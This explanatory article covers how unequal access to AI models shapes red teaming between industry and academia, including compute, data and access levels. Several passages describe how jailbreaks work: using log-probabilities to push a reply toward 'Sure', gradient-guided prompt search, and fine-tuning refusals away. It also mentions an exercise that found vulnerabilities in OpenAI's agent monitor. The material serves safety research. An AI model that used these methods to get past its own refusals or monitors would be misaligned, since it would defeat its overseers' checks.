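# Unequal access to AI models in industry and academia, and its effect on red teaming

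## Red teaming and the people who do it

Red teaming in artificial intelligence is the practice of attacking or provoking a system to find harmful or unwanted behavior before others do. Most of it now concerns large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word part. A tester might try to get a model to write instructions for a poison, reveal someone's private data or, if it can operate other software, break into a computer. Testers have very unequal access to these systems. A few companies own the strongest models and can inspect and alter every part of them, while a university researcher usually works through the same interface as any paying customer.

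The term "red teaming" comes from the military. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game, adopted by the Prussian army in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. The RAND Corporation, which ran military simulations for the US government during the Cold War, used red for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency used "red teams" to simulate attacks on classified computer systems, and in the 1990s organizations hired "tiger teams" for similar work. Less than a year after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red teaming exercise up to that time.

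Majumdar and colleagues think red teaming narrowed as it moved from the military to AI. A military red team challenged the assumptions of a plan before anyone carried it out, whereas most AI red teams look for faults in a model that already exists. The term has also become so loose that *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on how researchers compare the results of attacks, limits its detailed argument to jailbreaking, the attempt to get a model past its safety restrictions.

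### Benchmarks, capability evaluations and audits

A benchmark tests every model on the same questions or tasks with the same scoring rule, whereas a red team adapts its attack to what the system has just done. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts this adaptability as a key advantage, because testers can write inputs for a particular system and search for its worst behavior. But the results are harder to repeat, because they depend on the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools. A team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, especially if it had little access or money.

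In practice, red teaming and benchmarking are hard to separate. Researchers gather adversarial prompts into datasets and run the whole set unchanged against one model after another. AdvBench, a collection of 500 such prompts, appears as both a red teaming dataset and a benchmark in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026).

A capability evaluation measures what a system can do at full strength, for example whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. A refusal spoils the measurement because it hides an ability the model may well have. Evaluators therefore often prefer a helpful-only model, which the developer has trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Red teams, by contrast, usually try to break through the refusals. Companies increasingly rely on outsiders for capability evaluations before release, according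 to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), who add that these outsiders often get little time and limited access to the model and to information.

An audit checks a developer's claims or conduct. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) lists auditing separately from red teaming. In its account, the auditor sees restricted material and then either vouches for what the developer has said or publishes the material in anonymized or aggregated form. An auditor might not prompt the model at all. One organization can do both jobs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, did something close to an audit when it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 Sabotage Risk Report. It received the unredacted report, a draft of the company's internal review of it and written answers to questions, and it interviewed key employees. METR has also done red teaming much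 like that long practiced in cybersecurity. In an exercise it described in October 2026, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misbehavior, and found a number of new vulnerabilities.

### One request on its way through a deployed system

Someone might ask a commercial chatbot which cleaning products they should never mix. The question is harmless and the answer is useful, but it names household chemicals that give off a toxic gas when combined, which is close to the subjects that safeguards are meant to block.

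The request enters through a chat page or an API, which lets outsiders' programs send inputs to a company's model and receive outputs without having a copy of the model. Either way, the company's servers receive the text together with the identity of an account. The company or the maker of the app often adds instructions that the user does not see.

Many systems then apply an input filter called a safeguard classifier, a separate model that blocks text it scores as dangerous. It might estimate a 0.04 probability that the question concerns chemical weapons. If the company has set the threshold at 0.5, the question goes through. A lower threshold would stop more attacks but also block more harmless questions about cleaning a bathroom.

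Next the model cuts the text into tokens (words or word parts), turns each into a list of numbers and passes these through many layers of arithmetic. The weights are the numbers that training has fixed, billions of them in a large model, and they are the same for every user. The activations are the intermediate results that the layers compute for this one request. At the end the model gives every token *i* in its vocabulary a score *z*ᵢ, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

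*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The log-probability of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability, *p*ᵢ. If "bleach" has a probability of 0.6, its log-probability is about −0.51; for a token with a probability of 0.001, it is about −6.91. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

An attacker can use log-probabilities to tell which failed prompts came closer to working. The refusals look alike on the screen, but the log-probabilities might show that one change of wording raised the chance of a reply beginning with "Sure" from one in a million to one in a thousand. The attacker can then build on that change.

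If the user had asked how to fill a room with the gas, the model would probably have produced a refusal. Developers train models to do this by fine-tuning them, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. For refusals, the dataset pairs harmful requests with refusals. Training repeatedly computes gradients, which measure how much a slight change to each weight would raise or lower a chosen quantity, such as the probability of a refusal, and adjusts the weights accordingly. A tester who has the weights, unlike a customer on the chat page, can fine-tune the refusals away, or compute gradients for the input text and use them to pick the words most likely to defeat a refusal.

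Finally, another classifier filters the model's reply, sometimes while the model is still writing it. The advice about cleaning products passes, and the user sees it. When a request fails, someone outside the company often can't tell whether the model refused or a classifier blocked it, because both may produce the same short apology. An employee with access to the system's logs can check which happened.

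Testers commonly report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce the unwanted behavior, as judged by a stated test. If 40 of AdvBench's 500 prompts draw a harmful answer, the rate is 8 percent. The rate depends heavily on the test. A crude test that counts any reply containing harmful words would count a made-up bomb recipe. The rate also depends on the number of tries. If an attack works 5 percent of the time on each independent try, the chance that it works at least once in ten tries is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Two papers could therefore correctly report 5 and 40 percent for the same attack on the same model, depending on whether they allow one try or ten.

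### Who red teams, and what they can touch

Company staff have the deepest access. If its managers agree, a developer's own red team can work with the weights, unreleased models and the records of earlier tests. It can also switch off a filter to see how the model behaves unfiltered. In 2021, Avin and colleagues found that AI red teams were mostly in large industry and government laboratories, with some activity in universities and consultancies.

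Companies also hire or invite outsiders. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red teaming in organizations, includes people at outsourcing firms that test other companies' systems under contract and treat the job mainly as a search for technical risks. Some companies invite specialists in a field such as biology, or anyone who wants to try. Avin and colleagues mention that Twitter offered bounties in July 2021 to researchers who could find biases in its image-cropping algorithm. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) argues for red teaming by members of the public but acknowledges that few people have tried to organize it on a large scale. The contract or the rules of the event determine what these testers can access. They commonly get a working version of the product, sometimes before release, and seldom get the weights.

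Government institutes also red team models. The United States and the United Kingdom set up the first AI safety institutes, which research and test advanced models and advise on them. Much of their testing before release depends on developers volunteering for it. Governments can also have others do the testing. In February 2025, Scale AI, a commercial company, became the US institute's first independent evaluator. According to the company's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, developers could have Scale test their models and then choose whether the institute would see the results.

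Independent evaluation organizations, many of them nonprofits, also do red teaming, and a few gained unusual access in the autumn of 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors, but they cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

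A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can receive model checkpoints (saved versions of a model), source code, training data and access to monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation. Apollo is sending six people for four months, under what its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". Critics found this access too limited. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. The assessors still have far more access than customers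 do.

None of this access went to a university. An external evaluator is any person or organization outside a company that tests the company's model, often by agreement and before release, and need not be an academic. METR's staff at Anthropic are external evaluators who work for a nonprofit. Faculty, which is arranging adversarial testing with Anthropic, is the AI business of Accenture, a consulting firm. A doctoral student who attacks a chatbot for a thesis is also outside the company, but typically has no agreement with it and tests what is already on sale. Reports that "outsiders" have gained deep access can therefore be accurate even when that student's access hasn't changed.

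Academics can usually work with closed models through a paid interface, without access to the weights, and with open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Using such models, academics working without industry partners produced 39 of the 107 public red teaming datasets and repositories that Alvarado Garcia and colleagues identified, compared with 19 from industry alone. Five years earlier, Avin and colleagues had similarly observed that much of the knowledge about harm from AI came from academics and investigative journalists who had limited access and often hostile relations with the developers.

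### The claim in four premises

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that the unequal positions of industry and academia shape who can red team and also "what forms of red teaming become possible and valued". Their argument takes up two paragraphs near the end of the paper, and it comes apart into four premises:

1. Companies hold most of the computing power, the data and the strongest models.
2. Access limits which techniques a tester can try.
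3. Academics therefore depend on company interfaces and on company permission.
4. This pattern shapes which kinds of red teaming come to be valued.

The "therefore" in the third premise needs more support, because academics depend on companies only to the extent that they lack a good substitute. If an attack developed on an open-weight model also works on closed ones, a researcher can do much of the work without asking permission. If companies gave many universities the access that METR now has, academics would still need permission, but the limits on technique would matter less.

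The last premise is harder to establish because it concerns what caused a set of preferences. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues say that the imbalance explains why red teaming remains narrowly focused on technical exploits. But a tester needs only a chat window to find out how a model treats a speaker of a minority dialect, or what it tells a lonely teenager after an hour of conversation. The most technical attacks, those that use gradients, require access to the weights. It therefore seems that poor access should push academics toward the social questions. Even if the first three premises are true, the technical focus could have another cause, such as the training of computer scientists or the kind of result that their conferences accept.

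## What companies hold: computing power, data and unreleased models

Computing power is easier for outsiders to measure than the other resources companies are thought to hold. Chips draw electricity and sit in buildings that satellites can photograph, so researchers can estimate how many a company has even when it publishes nothing. They have much less evidence about user data, or about models that a company has trained but not released.

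### The compute divide

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) compared the computation used to train about 650 notable AI models, and counted a model as large if it ranked in the top quarter of models from its own period. Academic laboratories produced around 65 percent of the large models in the early 2010s and around 10 percent in the early 2020s. Teams made up only of industry researchers produced about 81 percent in 2022.

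A list of notable models can easily favor companies, because a company with millions of customers can make almost any model notable by putting it into a product. Besiroglu and colleagues therefore excluded models that were notable only for wide use or a prominent deployment. They kept those with a record-breaking result, historical importance or very high citation counts, and still found the academic decline.

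Government supercomputers did little to close the gap in computing power between academia and industry. The largest model of its type from an academic-led team is ProtT5-XXL, which works on protein sequences. The team trained it with the help of machines at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, but the training still took less than 1 percent of the computing used for industry's largest model.

In papers from NeurIPS 2021, a major machine learning conference, groups with industry ties reported hardware about five times as powerful as other groups'. Around 30 percent of industry teams were better equipped than the best-equipped academics. Some of the other industry teams had about the same hardware as university groups, so the gap comes largely from a well-equipped minority.

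Besiroglu and colleagues also looked at whether academics leave a subject as it becomes more expensive. Across 25 subfields and about 1.2 million publications from 2012 to 2021, a 10 percent rise in the use of words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in abstracts was associated with a 1.73 percent fall in the share of papers by purely academic teams. In language modeling the fall was 2.76 percent. Word counts can't show whether academics ran out of money or found other questions more interesting. Besiroglu and colleagues allow for both, citing the cost of chips and the shortage of engineers who can run a large cluster, but also that a small improvement in a well-studied field may offer little new insight.

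Their figures on code are more directly relevant to outside testing, because published code helps outsiders rerun an experiment and look for faults in it. In a small sample of 94 NeurIPS papers that presented a new model, purely academic teams published their code about 81 percent of the time. The estimate for purely industrial teams was about 32 percentage points lower.

A year earlier, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson had described the same shift in *Science*. In their data, industry's share of the ten biggest AI models rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021. Almost 70 percent of new AI PhDs from North American universities went to industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. Industry spent more than $340 billion on AI in 2021, while US government agencies outside defense spent $1.5 billion. The first figure is worldwide and the second covers only one government,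 but no plausible correction would bring the two close together. Thompson told MIT Sloan that the worry about academics getting priced out had come true.

The *Science* article also addressed testing, arguing that academics who can neither access industry's systems nor build competing ones will have trouble interpreting industry's models.

By 2025 universities had almost stopped producing notable AI models on their own. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, attributes 87 of that year's 95 notable models, or 91.6 percent, to industry. Academia produced one on its own and five in collaboration with companies. The list comes from the research organization Epoch AI, whose staff choose the models by hand for record results, historical significance or citations. It leaves out modest academic models that few people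 cite, but it is fairly good evidence of who makes the strongest models.

Developers share little of the models on the same list with outsiders. They offered 45 of the 95 through an API and withheld the training code for 80. Stanford HAI also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters (weights), training data size or training time for several of their most resource-intensive models.

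### Chips for safety researchers and chips for companies

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, gives outside machine learning safety researchers free access to computing power. By its own account, its cluster has 256 A100 chips, a type that Nvidia introduced in 2020. In March 2025 the largest known AI supercomputer was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 200,000 chips, with hardware worth $7 billion and a power demand of 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 American households.

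Counting chips understates the difference because Colossus's chips were faster. It ran on H100s and H200s, while the Center had 256 A100s, each of which does a little under a third as much arithmetic per second as an H100. The Center's capacity was therefore equal to about 80 H100s, and Colossus had roughly 2,500 times as much.

Few researchers can get access to the Center for AI Safety's computing cluster. At one point, the Center took new outside applicants only if they already had an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. It also announced on its application form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, that it was not accepting applications, explaining that its limited capacity was primarily for professors.

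Some universities have clusters of about the same size. EPFL, the Swiss technology institute in Lausanne, offers its researchers up to 32 machines with eight A100s each, or 256 in total. The University at Albany's AI Supercomputer has 192 A100s and 24 smaller chips. Red-teaming researchers have to share these machines with everyone else doing machine learning on campus.

Companies have since built sites with far more computing power than Colossus had in March 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Prometheus site reached the equivalent of about 760,000 H100s in May 2026, and that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since the late summer of 2024. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the New Carlisle site, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, first as of November. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037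 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Epoch bases these estimates on satellite images, permits and company announcements. It expects about four in five of its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, an error too small to matter for a ratio in the thousands.

Public computing has grown too, but more slowly. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year between 2019 and early 2025, while the leading government and university systems grew 1.9-fold. The largest public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22 percent of the performance of Colossus. The public share of all AI supercomputing fell from about 60 percent to about 15 percent, while the private share rose from under 40 percent to about 80 percent. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, and the true public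 share is probably lower because governments publish more about their machines than companies do. The public share also includes government laboratories, so universities have only part of that 15 percent.

An organization doesn't have to own a supercomputer to use one. Pilz and colleagues point out that public bodies can rent time on private systems through cloud services, and the United States and Britain have both started national programs to supply academics with computing. Companies also don't devote whole data centers to red teaming, and outsiders don't know how much computing they do devote to it. The ratios above therefore compare the computing power each side could draw on, and don't measure how much either side uses for testing.

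### Four kinds of data that stay inside

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists four kinds of information that only AI companies have: logs of users' conversations, reports of safety incidents, the data and methods used in fine-tuning, and the results of internal tests. The paper concludes that it is nearly impossible for outsiders to verify a company's safety claims. That is too strong for some claims, since anyone with an account can check whether a model refuses a given list of requests. But each of the four kinds of information would settle questions that prompting alone can't.

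Testers need user logs to learn how often a harmful response occurs in real use. A tester might play a depressed teenager through forty long conversations and find that the chatbot ends up encouraging self-harm in two of them. How often this happens to real teenagers depends on how many of them have conversations of that kind and how closely the tester's script resembles theirs, and only the logs contain this information. Researchers have some collections of real conversations, but Strauss and colleagues describe them as old or too heavily aggregated. Anthropic's Clio tool analyzes conversations while protecting privacy, but when Strauss and colleagues wrote, it covered users of Anthropic's own app and left out businesses that use the API.

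To find out whether a repair removed the cause of a failure or only blocked the wording that led to the first complaint, a tester needs incident reports that include the original exchange and an account of what the company changed. Without them, the tester can try prompts that seem similar and find that they don't reproduce the failure, but can't tell how close they are to the original. Public collections are a partial substitute. The AI Incident Database documented 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before, according to AI News, but it can list only incidents that somebody made public.

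Fine-tuning data would show whether a model was trained on the prompts used to test it. If none of the 500 AdvBench prompts produces a harmful answer, the developer may have trained the model to be cautious in general, or may have included those prompts, which anyone can download, in the refusal training. The attack success rate is zero in both cases. A tester can reword the prompts and check whether the success rate jumps, but a jump is ambiguous because the new wording may be a better attack. Someone with the dataset could search it for the prompts in a few minutes.

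Internal test results help show what a company knew about a model when it released it. If a developer reports that an attack succeeded in 2 percent of attempts, an outsider can't tell whether its red team ran one version of the test or ran ten and published the mildest result. An outsider who finds a serious fault also can't tell whether the staff missed it or found it and judged it tolerable. METR could look into questions like these when it reviewed Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report. Most outsiders have only what companies publish, and companies have been publishing less. According to a Fudan University commentary on the Stanford report, the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 to 40.

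Companies have some good reasons for keeping this material to themselves, though doing so still limits what outside testers can find out. Logs contain private conversations, and attackers may be able to copy prompts from a full incident report. Strauss and colleagues also acknowledge that disclosure could expose a company to lawsuits, and suggest legal protection for companies that open their data to researchers.

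### Models that are not yet public

A company's staff fine-tune and test its newest model, and may use it in their own work, while the public still has an older one. Some companies also give a small group of outsiders access before the general release. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a limited release of this kind in April 2026 and released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, six to ten weeks later. That interval is only a rough guide to how far the public was behind, because the two models are different and it excludes any time Anthropic's own staff had Mythos Preview before April.

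The ten weeks come on top of the time that academic work takes. A doctoral student who started on Fable 5 on the day of its release would need months to design attacks, run them, write a paper and get it through peer review. By then the company may well have a successor, released or not, and readers of the paper won't know whether it has the same faults. The company's own red team can test the successor during training and ask for changes.

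Outsiders also lack access to the versions of a model that its developer never releases. Developers save checkpoints throughout training and may keep a helpful-only model for their own evaluations. A tester could compare these with the released model to see whether a fault arose in the original training or in fine-tuning, but customers can't make that comparison because they have access only to the released model.

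If a company lets an unreleased model write code on its own systems, the model could do damage there before any independent researcher has had a chance to examine it. Nobody outside these companies can say how many such models exist. Stanford HAI counts notable models that only the developer or selected partners can use, but it can include only those that someone has announced.

### What three million questions cost

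Once a model is on sale, a tester can question it at so much per token. The bill depends mostly on how rare a failure the tester wants to rule out. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the rate at which that chance drops to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

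A thousand clean answers are compatible with a failure rate as high as 0.3 percent. To bound the rate at one in a million, a tester needs 3 million clean answers. That standard is reasonable for a very large service, because at 100 million requests a day, a failure rate of one in a million still means 100 failures daily.

Assume that each prompt and each answer is 500 tokens long, and that the company charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. The test then uses 1.5 billion tokens in each direction:

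- input: 1,500 million tokens × $4 per million = $6,000
- output: 1,500 million tokens × $20 per million = $30,000

The total is $36,000. The $4 and $20 are assumed for this example, because prices vary between models and change often. Changing either price by $1 changes the total by $1,500.

The other assumptions make the estimate low. Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and companies commonly bill it as output. With 4,500 tokens of reasoning per answer, the cost rises to $306,000. Testing whole conversations, as a researcher would want to do for the chatbot and the depressed teenager, costs even more because the model has to process all the earlier text again at each turn. A conversation of twenty exchanges, with 500 tokens each way, takes about 200,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens. That costs $1 at these prices if the company gives no discount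 for repeated text, so three million conversations would cost $3 million.

No team can read 3 million answers, so a second model usually judges them, at extra cost. If that model wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, the tester has 3,000 false alarms to check by hand. If one of the flagged answers is a real failure, the upper bound rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and the tester needs another 1.7 million queries to bring it back to one in a million.

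Even a perfect result would have limited meaning, because the formula requires independent trials, and 3 million rewordings of the same hundred requests count as far fewer than 3 million trials. The bound also applies only to the sort of prompt that the tester sampled, while an attacker can choose the one prompt that works instead of sampling at random.

### Whether academics need the computing

For a good deal of red teaming, limited computing power is less of a problem than it may seem. Running a model takes a tiny fraction of the computing needed to train it, and keeps getting cheaper. If a failure occurs once in a thousand tries, 3,000 queries have a 95 percent chance of revealing it and cost $36 at the prices above.

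Researchers with modest resources have also produced some of the best-known attacks. The Center for AI Safety says its cluster supported a project in which Andy Zou and colleagues found an automated way around the safeguards of GPT-4 and other systems. In another, Pranav Gade and colleagues spent a few hundred dollars to reduce how often Meta's Llama 2 refused harmful instructions to below 1 percent. So the number of chips in Colossus, or the share of models that industry trains, is weak evidence about who can find a fault.

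Computing matters more to academics who want to work on a model's weights, as many now do with models that companies have released for download. Stanford HAI notes that the largest reported models have stayed near a trillion parameters for three years. At two bytes per parameter, such a model takes up 2,000 gigabytes. The A100s in the Center's cluster have 80 gigabytes of memory each, so it takes 25 of them to hold the model, before computing any gradients. Fine-tuning all the weights by the usual method takes about eight times as much memory, or 200 A100s, which is more than the University at Albany has. Methods that adjust only a small part of the weights need far fewer chips, but they limit the experiment to changes in that part.

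Falling prices save testers less than expected, because testers move to newer models that reason at length and carry out longer tasks. A tenfold price cut would bring the $306,000 test with reasoning down to $30,600, only a little below the $36,000 cost of the original example.

Some of what companies hold is not for sale. An academic with an unlimited budget for queries could bound the failure rate of a public model as tightly as they liked. But they could test only what the company had chosen to sell, and they couldn't search the company's fine-tuning data for the AdvBench prompts.

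## Levels of access and the techniques each one permits

A company that sells a model decides which parts of the computation its customers can see and which they can change. The usual names for these levels of access come from software testing, where a "black-box" tester sees only a program's inputs and outputs. Casper, Kolt and colleagues adapted the names to AI and added two of their own in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024).

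### What a tester can see and change

Mathematically, a language model is a probability distribution over replies. If *x* is the prompt, *y* the reply and *θ* (theta) the weights, the model gives each possible reply the probability

*p*(*y* | *x*, *θ*) = *p*(*y*₁ | *x*, *θ*) × *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁, *θ*) × *p*(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂, *θ*) × …

where *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the tokens of the reply. Each factor is the probability of one token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The activations also depend on the text so far and on *θ*.

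A tester with black-box access chooses a prompt *x* and receives a response *y* drawn from the model's output distribution. The tester can't see this distribution, so they have to estimate it by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often each response appears. In a commercial product, the company also adds its own instructions to *x*, and a safeguard classifier may replace *y*.

Gray-box access adds some internal information or control. The company might return the log-probabilities of a few tokens, so a single query gives a number that a black-box tester would need thousands of replies to estimate. It might instead reveal some of the activations or offer fine-tuning as a service. With fine-tuning, the customer uploads examples, the company uses them to turn *θ* into new weights *θ*′, and the customer can then query the altered model without seeing either set of weights.

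White-box access is full access to *θ* and everything computed from it. The tester can obtain every probability, activation and gradient for any input, overwrite activations partway through the computation, and change the weights. Casper and colleagues call it "de facto white-box access" when testers can run any computation on the company's servers but can't copy the weights.

Outside-the-box access covers information about how a model was developed and what the company does with it, including training data, code, documentation, deployment details and the results of the company's own tests. METR had this kind of access when it reviewed Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report.

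The table gives the least access that each class of technique needs.

| Technique | Least access | What the tester sees or changes |
|---|---|---|
| Manual prompting | Black-box | Chosen prompts and the replies to them |
| Automated prompt search | Black-box (log-probabilities make it faster) | Many prompts, with a score for each reply |
| Gradient-guided search | White-box | How a small change to the input would alter the probability of a chosen reply |
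| Perturbing activations | White-box | Activations, which the tester overwrites |
| Fine-tuning | Gray-box if the company runs the training, white-box for a free choice of method | The weights |
| Reading internal representations | Gray-box if the company reveals the right activations, otherwise white-box | Activations, which the tester only reads |

De facto white-box access is enough for every technique in the table. Testers perturb activations to find out, for example, whether a model that has learned to refuse a harmful request can still produce the harmful answer. To read internal representations, they often train a probe, a small classifier that uses activations to predict something about the request, such as whether the user is a child.

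Researchers don't agree on where gray-box access ends. Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning among the techniques that gray-box access rules out. Charnock and colleagues, who classified the kinds of access outside evaluators can have, count fine-tuning on a tester's own data as gray-box. They call access white-box only if testers can also choose the loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Two evaluators with identical access could therefore describe it differently, which is a good reason for auditors to disclose what they could access and which methods they used, as Casper and colleagues recommend. The table follows Charnock and colleagues' usage.

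### The price of one gradient

Suppose a tester wants to know which changes to 20 tokens of a prompt would make the model more likely to begin its reply with "Sure". The model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. If each embedding has 4,096 numbers, the 20 tokens have 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 numbers in total. The gradient gives how fast the log-probability of "Sure" would rise or fall with a slight change to each number.

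One way to find the gradient is to change the numbers one at a time, a method known as finite differences. Call the full list of numbers *e* and the log-probability *L*(*e*). The tester measures *L*(*e*) once, adds a tiny amount *ε* to number *j* alone, measures again and divides:

gradient for number *j* ≈ [*L*(*e* with *ε* added to number *j*) − *L*(*e*)] / *ε*

That takes one query for the starting point and one for each number, or 81,921 queries.

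A tester with white-box access needs one forward pass, the ordinary computation from input to output, and one backward pass. The backward pass applies the chain rule of calculus from the output back to the input and produces all 81,920 results together. It takes roughly as much computation as two forward passes, so both passes together take about 27,000 times less computation than 81,921 queries.

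An attack needs a new gradient each time the prompt changes. Over 500 changes, finite differences would take about 41 million queries. If each query is 100 tokens long and returns one token, the queries would cost about $17,200 at the $4 and $20 prices assumed earlier. At ten queries a second, they would take 47 days. If the model is small, one modern chip can compute the gradients for the same 500 changes in minutes.

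An ordinary text interface doesn't allow even the slow method. The customer sends text, and the company's software looks up each token's embedding in a fixed table, so the customer can't add a tiny amount to just one of its 4,096 numbers. Changing "cat" to "cats" replaces all of them. The interface also returns words instead of *L*. A tiny change in the input might shift the probability of "Sure" by 0.001 or less, and measuring a probability near one half with a standard error of 0.001 requires counting about 250,000 replies. All 81,921 measurements would take about 20 billion replies. An interface that returned exact log-probabilities would remove the need for counting, but the customer still couldn't adjust the embeddings.

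The fixed table of tokens also hinders white-box testers. A gradient points toward a list of numbers that usually matches no token, so the attack can only use it as a hint about which tokens to try next. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that this makes gradients harder to use on language models than on image models, where pixels can change by small amounts and white-box attacks dominate. They also accept that some black-box methods, including evolutionary search and prompts written by people, are competitive against language models. They argue for having both kinds of attack because each finds different faults. Black-box attacks often consist of readable sentences, while gradient-guided attacks tend to produce apparently nonsensical strings that a person would be very unlikely to try.

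### Projects that researchers dropped

The second premise of the argument about unequal access, that researchers' level of access limits the techniques they can use, is nearly true by definition. It matters only if researchers wanted to use the techniques they couldn't try. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) looked for evidence of this in published papers and interviews.

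In April 2023, one review gathered the safety papers that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture had published since 2020, along with relevant papers that cited them. It sorted the 66 that remained after filtering into work on making models behave as users want (alignment), measuring what models do (evaluation), explaining their inner workings (interpretability) and keeping them reliable under attack or in unfamiliar conditions (robustness). It then tallied how the researchers in each paper had accessed the models they studied.

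| Subfield | Model built in-house | API | Open-source model | Several routes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 19 |
| Evaluation | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| Interpretability | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 25 |
| Robustness | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| All | 32 | 6 | 22 | 6 | 66 |

None of the alignment or interpretability papers relied on an API alone. Almost three quarters of the alignment papers fine-tuned a model, and interpretability papers made the most use of activations and other internals. In August 2023, of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, only OpenAI returned log-probabilities through its commercial API, for up to five tokens at a time. It was also the only one of the three to offer fine-tuning as a standard service, and only for its older GPT-3 models. No company gave API customers activations or gradients, and companies can withdraw the features they do offer.

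Company teams used their own organization's models in 26 of 37 papers. Academic teams did so in one of 18, and in the rest they used open-source models (10 papers), APIs (five) or a mixture (two).

The search began with the output of companies and a few other AI laboratories, so the totals can't show how common in-house models are in safety research as a whole. The comparison between subfields is more useful, and it fits the technique table, since researchers who needed internals used models whose internals they could access. Red teaming has no separate row. Bucknall and Trager put two well-known papers with "red teaming" in their titles under alignment, and the robustness row, which includes work on adversarial attacks, contains only seven papers.

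Bucknall and Trager also interviewed twelve researchers, because the counts can't show what researchers would have done with better access. Seven, all working mainly in academia, said access was a major factor in whether they pursued a project. One said that the lab had "settled on other projects to avoid the limitations". Another studied how fine-tuning changes a model's behavior and had to give up any project that had no practical way to fine-tune. Using the largest open-source models instead was too expensive and complicated. A third wanted to compare ordinary fine-tuning with fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its answers, but OpenAI's interface offered only the ordinary kind.

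Some research questions require both a capable model and access to its internals, and one interviewee could not get both in the same model. The interviewee wanted to find the mechanism that keeps track of substitutions, as when someone tells a chatbot to let X stand for sunflowers and then goes on talking about X. GPT-4 handled these substitutions easily, but its internals were closed. The open models had accessible internals but struggled with the task, which made the interviewee doubt that the mechanisms inside them were worth studying.

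Missing information about models also caused trouble. Bucknall and Trager cite an essay that attributed the narrow range of answers some models give to a form of training based on human ratings. After publication, its author learned from several sources that the model had never gone through that training.

Twelve interviews is a small sample, and people may overstate how much an obstacle hindered them. Still, the accounts are specific, and they support the second premise for work that requires fine-tuning or access to model internals, but much less for red teaming through prompts. Interviewees said that researchers could learn a lot about how models behave from inputs and outputs alone, although a doctoral student complained about the cost of running enough queries for a statistically significant result.

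### What black-box tests miss

Casper and colleagues argue that even a well-funded auditor will produce weak evidence if they can only send prompts. They start from the premise that no finite number of good replies can rule out a failure unless the auditor makes assumptions about the untested inputs.

White-box methods can provide a different kind of evidence from prompting. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor might worry that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. With prompts alone, the auditor can compare its answers to both groups, but an untested question could still reveal a bias. With access to the model's activations, the auditor can train a probe to predict the user's politics from them. If every probe fails, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics in that conversation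 and so can't adjust its answers to them.

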